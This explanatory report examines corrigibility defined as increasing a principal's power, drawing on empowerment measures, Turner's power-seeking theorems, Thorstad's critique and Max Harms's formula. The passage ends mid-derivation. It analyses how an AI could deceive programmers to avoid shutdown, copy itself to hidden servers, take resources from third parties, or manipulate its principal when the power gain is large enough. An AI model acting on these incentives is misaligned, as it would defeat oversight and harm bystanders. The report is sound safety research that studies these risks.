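# When an AI maximizes its principal's power: resource acquisition, power concentration and harm to third parties

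## What it means to increase someone's power, and who else is affected

In AI safety research, corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept, and help with, correction, modification and shutdown by its principal, the person or group in charge of it. Some researchers have proposed making an AI corrigible by giving it the goal of preserving or increasing its principal's power, which roughly means the principal's ability to achieve whatever goals they turn out to have. The aim is to keep humans in control of AI systems that may become more capable than humans.

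Suppose the owner of a small firm tells a capable AI agent only to keep them able to do whatever they may later want, then goes on holiday. The owner has not asked the AI to make money, but more money would let them hire staff, buy out a competitor or retire, and the AI does not know which they will choose. More computing power would let the AI carry out a wider range of later orders, and a friendly city council would leave more of the owner's possible plans open than a hostile one. Money, computing power and influence are therefore useful before the owner has chosen a plan, and other people want them too.

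Whether an AI that maximizes its principal's power would behave like this, and at whose expense, depends on whose power the objective counts, whether gathering resources is the best way to increase that power, and what would hold the AI back. Even an AI that obeys its principal perfectly could harm the people it does not serve, which is a different risk from the more familiar one of an AI escaping human control.

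Third parties are the people an AI affects who are not its principal. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call them bystanders and give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant. The assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for the manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work. This can happen without the assistant detecting it, because its objective doesn't include the team's flexibility. How many people count as third parties depends on how broadly one defines the principal. If the principal were the whole team, the same bookings would fail to serve it.

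### From a shutdown button to the principal's power

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the notion to deal with a problem about agents that maximize a fixed score. Such an agent will usually get a higher score if it goes on maximizing that score in the future, so it has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change its goal or switch it off. They listed four conditions for a corrigible agent:

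- It at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new systems or modifies itself.

They then studied the shutdown button alone. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press and none to cause it, build only successors that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. They knew of no design that met all five requirements.

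An example shows why this is hard. Suppose ordinary work is worth 10 points to the agent, shutting down when told to is worth 2, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. The agent expects 6 points. Now suppose that deceiving the programmers would reduce the value of its work to 9 points but cut the chance of a press to 10%. The agent would then expect 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3 points, so it does better by deceiving them. If shutdown were worth 20 points, the agent would gain by provoking the programmers into pressing the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. It gains nothing from influencing them either way only if work and shutdown are both worth 10 points.

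Matching the payoffs removes the agent's incentive to interfere with the button, but it gives the agent no reason to keep anybody able to use it. Even if the button works, the programmer who should press it may believe a false report that all is well, be locked up, or not understand what the AI is doing. This is the main reason for defining corrigibility through the principal's power. The definition is meant to protect a person's real ability to correct the AI, and the last condition on the 2015 list already refers to an ability. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, go further and make this the AI's only goal, an approach they abbreviate as CAST. Max Harms has also proposed a formula for it.

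Potham and Harms want the principal to be able to understand, guide and modify the AI's architecture, goals and actions, and the consequences of those actions. Power over the consequences extends beyond the AI itself, because undoing what an AI has done may take money, legal authority or other people's cooperation. An AI that takes this part of the aim seriously therefore has some reason to make sure its principal has plenty of all three.

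Other definitions of corrigibility are narrower. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes it as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) defines a goal as corrigible if it gives the AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to the goal. An AI could satisfy Hudson's definition without making its principal richer or more influential.

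Corrigibility also does not guarantee good results, even for the human in charge. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proves this for a one-round game in which an assistant can act, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. A policy in that game can meet the shutdown requirements and still leave the human worse off on average, or benefit the human while violating the requirements. The game has only one human, so the result does not cover losses to third parties.

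### Measuring power in bits

Saying that an AI increases someone's power requires a measure of power. One of the oldest in this literature comes from research on artificial life. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a score that would be useful to any organism or robot, whatever its task. They noticed that animals strive for dominance, people and states for money and control, and Othello players for mobility, the number of moves open to them. All of these keep many options open for later. They named their score empowerment and borrowed its definition from communication theory.

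The idea is to treat a person's actions as a signal and what the person later perceives as the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the largest amount of information, in bits, that the actions can carry into the later perception:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n})$$

Here $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions beginning at time $t$, $S_{t+n}$ is what the person senses at the end of the sequence, and $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable reveals about the other. The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions, so the result depends on what the person could do, whatever they actually do.

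In simple cases the formula reduces to counting. If a person can reliably bring about any one of $k$ distinguishable outcomes, each outcome reveals exactly which choice the person made, and the information is greatest, at $\log_2 k$ bits, when all $k$ choices are equally likely. A working button, which the owner can press or leave alone, gives 1 bit. An AI that reliably obeys sixteen different commands, each with its own visible result, gives its owner 4 bits. A choice among a hundred buttons that all do the same thing gives none. Unreliability also reduces the information, so a two-way switch that produces the wrong result 11 percent of the time gives only about half a bit.

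Klyubin and colleagues also calculated the empowerment of an agent on an open grid that can step to a neighbouring cell or stay put. Five moves can take it to any of 61 cells, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. When they added a box that the agent could not move, the figure fell to as little as 5.86 near the box, because some cells were now out of reach. When the agent could push the box, the figure rose to as much as 7.79, because the agent could now also choose where the box ended up. They call the pushable box "an extra reservoir for empowerment". Gathering resources such as money increases a person's empowerment in the same way, since anything a person can control and observe adds to the total.

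The definition also fits the reasons for caring about the principal's power. Once an agent is dead, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. Control that the person cannot perceive does not count either. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, mentions a neurosurgeon who can see that you are able to make a particular neuron in your brain fire. If you never perceive any result, directly or indirectly, you will not know that you have this control. Keeping a principal from perceiving the effects of their actions therefore lowers their empowerment, much as imprisonment does.

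Third parties have empowerment too, and the same calculation shows how much they lose. If two meeting rooms are free at ten o'clock, a colleague of the manager with the scheduling assistant can book either room or neither. These three possible outcomes give the colleague about 1.58 bits of empowerment. If the assistant has already reserved both rooms, only one outcome is left and the colleague has 0 bits.

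Yang and colleagues use a variant, effective empowerment, which drops the maximum and measures the information that a person's actions carry under the policy the person actually follows. Someone who could press either of two buttons but always presses the left one has 1 bit of empowerment and 0 bits of effective empowerment. Yang and colleagues illustrate effective empowerment with two agents locked in separate rooms, one of them with a key, and say that the agent with the key has more of it even if it chooses not to leave. Strictly, that is true of empowerment but not of effective empowerment, because a key that its holder never uses adds nothing to effective empowerment. Effective empowerment can therefore stay the same when a third party loses an option they had not yet needed.

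### Power as the ability to attain goals

Counting a person's options doesn't measure how useful those options are. For example, one person might control a lamp with sixteen brightness levels, while another controls only whether the front door is locked. Over a single step, the lamp gives 4 bits and the door gives 1. But if each person is equally likely to have any one of ten tasks, nine of which require leaving the house and one of which requires a particular brightness, the person who controls the door can do nine of the ten, while the person who controls the lamp can do only one.

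The second family of measures follows this reasoning. Roughly, one lists the goals a person might have, works out the best result the person could get for each, and takes the average:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim Q}\left[V^*_g(s)\right]$$

$Q$ is a probability distribution over possible goals, and $V^*_g(s)$ is the best score attainable for goal $g$ from situation $s$. Somebody has to choose $Q$, and a different choice can reverse the ranking of the door and the lamp. Empowerment avoids that choice but requires choosing how far ahead to look and which outcomes count as distinguishable. Looking further ahead would greatly raise the door's empowerment relative to the lamp's, because so much lies beyond the door.

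For the firm owner on holiday, the two approaches largely agree, because money both opens more outcomes and serves more goals. Klyubin and colleagues, writing about organisms and robots, remark that someone who does not know what to do should choose actions that lead to "higher status, more power, money and control". An AI that does not know what its principal will want is in much the same position when it acts for the principal. Klyubin and colleagues' example of status among chimpanzees also hints at the problem for third parties, since one animal gains rank in a group only as another loses it.

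### Resources, and who ends up controlling them

According to an older argument, known as instrumental convergence, agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Nick Bostrom later refined the argument into a general thesis, and later theorems gave parts of it a mathematical form. An agent with more money and computing power can usually do more towards its final goal, whether that is making paperclips or curing a disease, and an agent that someone has switched off can do nothing. The same reasoning applies when the goals belong to a principal.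 If resources help with most goals, they help with most of the goals a principal might have, so an AI whose task is to keep all of those goals within reach has a reason to acquire resources.

"The AI gathers power" can describe three quite different events, though.

In the first case, the AI gathers power for itself. For example, it copies itself to servers its principal doesn't know about, or moves money into accounts only it can open. Soares and colleagues had this case in mind. An AI that succeeded in maximizing its principal's power would avoid it, because it leaves the principal with less power. Third parties may also be worse off.

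An AI can also gather power for its principal unasked, as in the example of the firm owner. The owner returns to a larger bank balance and a friendlier council, can spend the money and can switch the AI off. This is not necessarily a failure by the standards of the 2015 list. Yet no human decided that the firm should have this influence, and whoever had it before has lost it.

Potham and Harms expect a properly corrigible AI not to acquire resources for its principal unasked. Under their proposal, resource acquisition "occurs only as directed by and for the principal". That describes how the AI ought to behave, and it does not follow from the word "empower" alone. If more resources make the principal more powerful, an AI that maximizes the principal's power needs some further reason to wait for directions. Acting unasked might itself take control away from the principal, or the designers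 might add a separate rule against it. Harms's formula has drawn a similar worry. A commenter on a forum post by Harms suggested a repair but conceded, without offering a proof, that it "doesn't prevent it [the AI] from accumulating resources and giving them to the user".

Finally, the AI may gather power because its principal told it to. Potham and Harms give the example of a principal who asks for maximum company profits. Their AI asks about the time horizon, the limits on its methods and whether it should flag harm to outsiders, and it promises that the principal can change or halt the objective at any time. Here a human has made the decision and can be held responsible for it, but the outsiders' protection depends on the principal's reply. If the principal answers that any method will do and that the AI need not mention the harm, an AI whose only goal is to serve the principal's control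 has no reason of its own to refuse.

In practice, it is hard to separate acting unasked from acting on orders, because almost any broad instruction leaves the AI to choose the means. A manager who says "keep my calendar flexible" has neither asked the AI to book every meeting room on the floor nor ruled it out. A colleague who cannot find a room loses 1.58 bits whether or not the manager asked for the bookings.

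## Power-seeking theorems, applied to an AI that serves its principal's power

The claim that resources help with most goals began as an informal argument. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a related but narrower claim about agents that pursue their own rewards and have no principal. Part of the mathematics also applies to an AI that serves a principal's power, and the conclusion about resources is easier to reach in that case.

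### POWER as average optimal value

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, which consist of a finite set of situations, called states, the actions an agent can take in each state, and the chance that each action leads to each state. A reward function $R$ gives every state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that maximizes total discounted reward, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total it collects from state $s$ under $R$.

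Their measure, which they write in capitals as POWER, averages that total over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

This is the earlier average over possible goals, with $\mathcal{D}$ in place of $Q$ and two adjustments. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The fraction in front turns the total, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1, into an average reward per step.

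Turner's plain-language explainer of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives an example where an agent chooses candy, a chocolate bar or a hug, and then stays with its choice. Each has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ such draws averages $n/(n+1)$, so the starting state, with three options, has a POWER of 3/4. After the agent takes the candy, it has one option left, so its POWER is 1/2.

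An action seeks POWER only relative to another action, when it leads on average to states with more POWER than the other does. The explainer gives the example of a clown who steals millions from organized crime and then burns the money. Stealing the money sought POWER and burning it gave POWER up, so the question of whether the clown was seeking power has no single answer.

### What "most reward functions" means

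POWER depends on the choice of $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ puts all its probability on reward functions that reward only being switched off, the switched-off state has the most POWER. For a more general result, Turner and colleagues take a reward function, consider every way of reshuffling its values among the states, and count how many of the reshuffled versions a claim holds for.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show the vote on a tiny version of the video game Pac-Man with three possible endings, in which Pac-Man dies to a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. Values of 10, 5 and 0 points can be assigned to these endings in six ways. Dying is worth 10 in two of them and eating a fruit is worth 10 in the other four, so staying alive wins by four votes to two. The count is the same for any starting reward function that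 gives the three endings different values.

The general proof requires a symmetry in which the options on the larger side of a choice contain a copy of the options on the smaller side. Swapping states in pairs must match everything the agent could do on the smaller side to something it could do on the larger side. Every reward function that favours the smaller side then has a partner, with the rewards swapped, that favours the larger side, so at least as many reward functions favour the larger side as the smaller.

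In Turner and colleagues' main example, an agent stands at a junction between two rooms. The right-hand room has two states, and the agent can settle in either. The left-hand room also has two states, but the agent can settle in only one. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and γ close to 1, the POWER is 2/3 in the right-hand room, about 0.58 in the left-hand room and 1/2 in a state where the agent has shut down. Going right is therefore optimal for most reward functions.

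Exact copies are rare, so Turner and colleagues also prove a result that makes weaker assumptions about the environment but applies only to an agent that cares solely about its average reward over unlimited time. For such an agent, only the states or cycles in which it can settle matter. Models often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent cannot leave. If there are at least two other states in which the agent could stay, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

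"Most" here counts reshuffled reward functions without weighting them by how likely people are to write each one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward. The proofs also don't cover the two points that matter most to third parties. The claim that optimal agents gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment" is a conjecture, and Turner and colleagues write that they "do not yet formally understand if, when, or why" POWER-seeking tends to disempower others.

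### Agents that fall short of optimal

Trained systems are rarely optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli show that retargetability can replace optimality in the vote. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing a setting it takes as input, such as a reward function, can redirect its choice. More exactly, suppose that for every setting under which it chooses from a small set of outcomes A, there are $n$ reshuffled settings under which it chooses from a larger set B, with no reshuffled setting counted twice. Then, among the reshuffled versions of any setting, at least $n$ times as many lead to B as lead to A. A decision-maker that always picks the same outcome from A is not retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

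They illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must leave the first room to reach the rest of the game. DQN, a 2015 reinforcement learning algorithm, explores so poorly that no reward for collecting items gets it out of that room, so nobody can retarget it to the rooms beyond. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores well enough that changing the reward probably can retarget it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable.

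An assistant is designed to be retargetable. The principal's order is the setting, and the assistant is useful because different orders produce different results. If most of the orders a principal might give require more resources than the principal has, an obedient assistant will have to acquire resources under most orders, even if nobody told it to value power. An AI that maximizes its principal's power also has a reason to acquire them before any order arrives.

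### Putting the principal in the agent's place

In the theorems, the agent pursues some reward and power is a by-product. Under a principal-power objective, the agent is scored on power directly, and that power belongs to its principal. These differences change the argument in several ways.

An agent with a goal of its own sometimes chooses the option that gives it less power. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where going north keeps three final states within reach, with a POWER of 3/4, while going north-east keeps only two of those three, with a POWER of 2/3. Going north-east is still optimal with probability 2/3, because north is a detour for an agent whose favourite state lies to the north-east. An AI that scored only the POWER of the next state would go north every time.

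Agents with goals also use up their power eventually. The explainer compares them to consumers, who gain money in order to spend it. An AI that scores only what its principal could still do has no reason of its own to use up that power, and its score falls when the principal orders something that uses up a lot of it.

The shutdown result doesn't carry over directly. In the theorems, an agent that is switched off has only one option left, but a principal who switches off the AI can still do whatever they can do unaided.

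The largest change is that the vote becomes unnecessary. Let $O$ be the set of outcomes the principal can bring about by giving the AI an order, and let $O'$ be the set they can bring about once the AI has gathered more resources. If $O'$ contains everything in $O$, then for every goal $g$

$$\max_{o \in O'} g(o) \;\ge\; \max_{o \in O} g(o)$$

Adding outcomes to a set cannot lower the value of the best one for any given goal, so it cannot lower the average of that value over goals, whatever the value distribution $Q$. Unlike the theorems, this argument needs no reshuffling or symmetry, because the larger set contains the smaller set itself, not just a copy. The average rises if $Q$ gives some probability to a goal that one of the new outcomes serves better than any of the old ones.

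The argument rests on three assumptions, and each can fail.

**Acquisition has no downside by the AI's score.** Effort and risk might count against it, and so might the loss of an outcome. Suppose the firm owner on holiday wants a business that never put pressure on the council. If the AI has already pressured the council, that outcome is no longer possible, so $O'$ no longer contains $O$.

**The AI can use the resources as ordered.** In the explainer's example, banknotes would be of little use to someone living alone near Alpha Centauri. Knowledge matters as much. Turner and colleagues observe that there is a policy under which you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win. They therefore define a version of POWER that counts only what an agent knows how to do. Their example has five final states, two of which can be reached only through two particular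 actions out of $10^{10^{10}}$. With uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing has a POWER of 1/2, one that knows how to reach three of the states has 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five has 5/6. An AI could thus raise its principal's power, at no loss to anyone else, by showing them how to reach states that were already available to them.

More resources benefit the principal only if the AI still follows the principal's orders. Otherwise, they only increase what the AI can do.

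### Two households

None of these papers works through the effect on other people's options, so here is an invented example. There are eight goals, which require 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7 units of some resource. A household with $m \le 7$ units can attain the $m+1$ goals that require $m$ units or fewer, so its empowerment is $\log_2(m+1)$ bits. The principal and a neighbour start with 3 units each, and an AI serves only the principal.

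| What the AI does | Principal's units | Principal's bits | Neighbour's units | Neighbour's bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2.00 | 3 | 2.00 |
| Takes 1 unit from the neighbour | 4 | 2.32 | 2 | 1.58 |
| Takes 2 units | 5 | 2.58 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Takes all 3 units | 6 | 2.81 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Collects 3 unowned units instead | 6 | 2.81 | 3 | 2.00 |
| Collects 4 unowned units instead | 7 | 3.00 | 3 | 2.00 |

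If the AI maximizes the principal's bits and there is nothing unowned to collect, it takes everything the neighbour has. Each unit it takes adds fewer bits to the principal than the one before and removes more from the neighbour. The last unit adds 0.22 bits and removes a whole bit, but the AI's score includes only the principal's gain. If the score included both households' bits, taking everything would lower it from 4 to 2.81, so the AI would leave the neighbour alone.

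Taking the unowned units does no harm here, because the neighbour can afford exactly what they could before. This result depends on counting only what each household currently holds. A measure that included future holdings would show a loss if the neighbour had been about to collect the same units.

At 7 units the principal can attain every goal, so the AI has no incentive to gather more. If the neighbour had started with 5 units, the AI would have taken 4 and left 1. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER has a similar upper limit in general, which it reaches when an agent can get to every state in one step and stay there. Real principals may have goals with no such limit, so how much an AI would gather depends heavily on which goals $Q$ includes.

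In the same example, if the principal is equally likely to want any of the eight goals, and a goal counts as 1 when attained and 0 otherwise, the average over goals is 4/8 with 3 units and 7/8 with 6. If the principal will only want goals that need 3 units or less, the average is 1 either way, so taking the neighbour's units gains nothing and the slightest penalty would stop the AI. But the AI doesn't know what the principal will want, which is a reason to spread $Q$ widely.

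If the principal can send the AI only four different orders, their empowerment cannot exceed 2 bits, however much the household owns. The AI would do better to improve communication before gathering anything, but after that the neighbour's units would matter again.

Turner and colleagues show that if an agent can move between two states in either direction in one certain step, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, that is 0.01. So if the principal could take the neighbour's units at any moment and return them as easily, a far-sighted POWER score would give the AI almost no reason to take them in advance, though the neighbour would still lose them once the principal asked for them. The AI has more reason to act unasked when the opportunity might disappear, for instance because the neighbour is about to spend the units or buy a lock.

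### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case against using the theorems to predict that AI systems will disempower humanity in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He separates three claims: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

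That reply works only for an agent with other values. CAST, the proposal to make corrigibility an AI's only goal, deliberately leaves them out. If the designers measured corrigibility purely by the principal's power, the AI would give the neighbour's loss no weight in itself. They could add other values or a rule against taking things, but the neighbour's protection would then come from those additions.

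His point about degree applies fully to the principal version. The fact that more resources never lower the score doesn't show that an AI would gather enough to threaten society, or that it could. The AI in the two-household example stops at 7 units.

Thorstad also objects that Turner and colleagues move from keeping options open to gathering resources without much argument. This objection has less force against the principal version, which assumes that resources add outcomes and scores those outcomes directly. But Thorstad cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people can itself close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with, and this does apply to the principal version. Suppose a neighbour with at least 1 unit will join in any of the principal's projects, so that the principal can pursue each goal within their resources either alone or with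 the neighbour. With 5 units and a willing neighbour, the principal has 12 possible outcomes, or 3.58 bits. Taking the neighbour's last unit would reduce this to 7 outcomes and 2.81 bits, so the AI leaves it. This protects the neighbour only as far as their participation gives the principal more options.

He criticizes the reshuffled votes most sharply. He argues that an agent with a particular reward function has no reason to care what other reward functions would have recommended. The vote could matter only if designers or environments might easily have produced one of the reshuffled versions, and nobody has shown that. His example is an agent that could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most of these acts are immoral, but that is no reason to expect a moral agent to choose one of them.

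None of this applies to the version about a principal's power, which doesn't rely on counting reward functions. The designers have chosen the objective, and the neighbour loses under it. Thorstad is right that we should expect designers to exercise judgement, and designers who saw the problem might well pick a different objective.

An older model that Thorstad discusses fits an AI serving its principal's power even better. In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares described an agent that allocates resources among regions of a universe, with a separate utility for each region. They proved that if the agent is indifferent to a region, and that region's resources would produce more utility elsewhere, the best strategy includes taking resources from it. If the agent cares about the region only up to some limit, it still takes resources from it whenever the gain elsewhere exceeds that limit.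 Thorstad replies that designers could give the region where humans live a large weight. The agent would then move resources into the human region from less favoured ones, which he calls "not obviously a bad thing".

Under a principal-power objective, the favoured region contains only the principal, and the other regions contain everyone else. The objective gives those people zero weight by definition, even if the designers make no error. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks why anyone would build an agent that gives human disempowerment far less weight than it should. Giving an AI a principal-power objective would be one way to do this to third parties by accident, although the people who lost out might be a few competitors and not all of humanity.

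By the counting argument, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown because shutdown is a single state. In Thorstad's Dreamland problem, designers replace that state with a huge network of harmless ones, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same argument, most reward functions would now favour going to Dreamland. Either a sophisticated agent would recognize that all these states are much the same, in which case we learn little about shutdown from the counting either, or designers have an easy fix.

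Measuring a principal's power in bits creates another version of Dreamland. An AI could add 10 bits by giving its principal a dial with 1,024 visible settings. If the principal can use the dial and also spend the household's units, the neighbour's 3 units still add 0.81 bits. They lose nearly all their value only if the principal must choose between the dial and the goals. In that case they raise the number of possible outcomes from 1,028 to 1,031, which adds about 0.004 bits. Averaging over goals that the principal might plausibly have would make the dial add almost no power, since hardly anyone wants a particular dial setting, but it would also restore the value of the neighbour's units.

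Finally, Thorstad objects that the theorems describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity yet unable to understand why they shouldn't. In the 2026 paper he reports asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up its research, and it refused on moral grounds. A sensible answer in one conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do over months of unsupervised work, but it does suggest that an assistant built from a language model could have moral scruples. Those scruples might protect the neighbour, but an AI with corrigibility as its only goal would have to set them aside whenever they conflicted with its principal's control.

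### Turner's own reservations

In May 2023 Turner added a note to the top of his explainer. He still thought the post "correct in its narrow technical claims" but called it "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. Turner and Tadepalli explain that training uses reward to update a network. This does not guarantee that the trained network will try to get reward, particularly in situations unlike those it trained on. A theorem about what is optimal for most reward functions may therefore have little bearing on how trained systems behave.

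This reservation applies to the principal version when someone tries to build it. A network rewarded whenever its principal's power increased might learn to gather money whether or not the principal can still direct it, or might learn something unrelated to power. The reservation applies much less to an AI that explicitly calculates its principal's power and picks the plan with the highest score.

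In his note, Turner is less critical of his paper with Tadepalli, which he credits with moving away from optimal policies and treating reward more realistically. It is also the paper relevant to ordinary assistants, since it requires only that a different order from the principal can lead to a different outcome.

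## Max Harms's formula for corrigibility as the principal's power

In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a formula that scores an AI by its principal's power. He retracted it the next year, for a reason that has little to do with third parties. It is still worth working through because it makes CAST specific enough to calculate whether such an AI would gather resources.

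Harms proposed CAST as an alternative to an older plan, which was to build an AI with a useful goal, such as curing cancer, and make it corrigible as well. Robert Wiblin, summarizing an interview with Harms, explains that this plan is fragile because the useful goal gives the AI reasons to resist correction. Harms leaves out the useful goal, so a CAST agent would work on cancer only because its principal had told it to.

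Harms hopes his formula avoids power-seeking because some goals give an AI no use for power. He imagines Sleepy-Bot, an AI whose only goal is to switch itself off. However intelligent it became, it would gain nothing from taking over the world. Sleepy-Bot is useless, and Harms was looking for a goal that also gives an AI no reason to take over but still lets it do useful work.

Harms has in mind a principal that is one person or a small group, for instance five people whom governments have chosen for their wisdom. He doesn't think a company's ordinary users should be part of the principal. A CAST assistant would be helpful and harmless to its users because the principal had told it to be, so users are third parties in this report's terms.

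In Harms's English definition, a corrigible agent robustly acts to give its principal the power to fix flaws in the agent's structure, thoughts and actions, including the consequences of those actions. It also avoids creating problems that the principal didn't foresee. This sounds much narrower than power in general, since the firm owner on holiday would need to be able to correct the AI but not to buy out a competitor.

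Harms's definition is less narrow than it seems, because it also covers obedience if inaction counts as a mistake, as he argues. If the principal tells the AI to draw cats, the AI regards the order as a correction of its error of not drawing cats. By that reasoning, anything the AI could do and isn't doing is an error that the principal might want to correct, so the power to correct the AI includes the power to get whatever the AI could get. In *5. Open Corrigibility Questions*, Harms (2024) leaves open whether restricting the goal to the agent's structure, thoughts, actions and their consequences matters at all. His formula omits the restriction and measures power over any chosen part of the world, which he calls the domain.

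### Queen Alice's dinner

For Harms, a person has power when their values shape the world through their actions. His example is the power that Alice, a queen with many servants, has over her dinner. She values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50 on a scale from −100 to 100. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the other dishes 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other two dishes 15% of the time.

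Alice therefore gets pizza 64.5% of the time and each of the other dishes 17.75% of the time, so her dinner is worth 44.5 on average. To measure how much of this comes from her own order, Harms compares it with the dinner she would get if someone with random values had placed the order. Each dish would then be equally likely, and dinner would be worth 13.3 to her. The difference, about 31, is her local power.

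In symbols, for an environment $x$ and values $v$:

$$\text{localPower}(x,v)=\mathbb{E}_{\substack{v'\sim Q,\;a\sim P(A|x,v)\\ d\sim P(D|x,v',a)}}\big[v(d)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\substack{v'\sim Q,\;a'\sim P(A|x,v')\\ d'\sim P(D|x,v',a')}}\big[v(d')\big]$$

Here $a$ is the order Alice gives with her own values, and $a'$ is the order she would give with other values $v'$ drawn from the value distribution $Q$. These orders lead to the outcomes $d$ and $d'$ respectively. $P$ is the AI's best estimate of how the world works, including how people choose their orders and what the servants do with them.

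If the servants always bring what Alice ordered, dinner is worth 70 to her and her local power rises to about 56.

Harms then supposes that the servants read Alice's body language and always bring her favourite dish, whatever she orders. She eats better than ever, but her local power is 0. This is because the servants see the random values $v'$ in both halves of the formula. If they respond only to these values, they bring the same dinners in both halves, and the difference between the halves is 0. The formula therefore measures how much the principal's orders matter, not how well the principal is doing.

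A commenter asked why the AI wouldn't manipulate Alice into ordering whatever is easiest to provide. Harms replied that if she orders pizza regardless of her values, her order is the same as the random person's, and her power is again 0.

### From power to corrigibility

Local power depends on what Alice actually values. To get a measure of her situation alone, Harms averages local power over all the values she might have had:

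$$\text{power}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\big[\text{localPower}(x,v)\big]$$

$Q$ is fixed in advance and gives simpler values more weight. Harms doesn't base it on the AI's real beliefs about what Alice wants, because the AI could then raise her power by making her values more random, which he calls a really bad idea. But fixing $Q$ also means that nothing the AI learns about its principal can change $Q$. Suppose the firm owner has said for years that they want a small business and a quiet life. In the two-household example, an AI that knew its principal would only want modest things had no reason to take the neighbour's units. In Harms's formula, such knowledge doesn't remove the reason to acquire more, because the AI must keep the owner able to pursue values that the owner plainly doesn't have.

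Next comes the AI's own contribution. Harms compares the principal's expected power when the AI follows a policy $\pi$ with their expected power under the null policy $\pi_0$, in which the AI does nothing:

$$\text{empowerment}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{power}\mid\pi\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\text{power}\mid\pi_0\big]$$

Harms calls this empowerment, but it is unrelated to the empowerment that Klyubin and colleagues measure in bits, so "power gain" is a less ambiguous name.

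A power gain alone would leave the AI free to rewrite the principal's values if that made the principal more powerful. Harms therefore multiplies it by a measure of how similar the principal's values are to what they would have been under the null policy:

$$\text{corrigibility}(\pi)=\text{empowerment}(\pi)\times\text{sim}\big(P(V|\pi),\,P(V|\pi_0)\big)$$

The similarity is 1 when the two distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they become more different. One function Harms suggests is $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

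An invented example shows how strong this protection is. Suppose Alice has a 50% chance of becoming a vegetarian if left alone, and the AI's persuasion raises this to 90%. $D$ is then 0.37 and the similarity is 0.69. If the persuasion raises the power gain from 30 to 40, the score falls from 30 to 27.7 and the AI leaves her alone. If it raises the power gain from 30 to 50, the score rises to 34.6 and the AI goes ahead. A large enough gain in power can therefore outweigh the penalty for manipulating the principal.

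The similarity term covers only the principal's values, so the formula would not penalize an AI for persuading the city council to view the principal's firm more favourably.

### What more dishes are worth

Harms doesn't vary the number of dishes, but the calculation is short. Let there be $n$ dishes, and let Alice's value for each be an independent draw, uniform between −100 and 100. She always orders her favourite, and the servants always bring it. The best of $n$ such draws averages $100(n-1)/(n+1)$. A random person's order is worth 0 to her on average, so nothing comes off, and

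$$\text{power}=100\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

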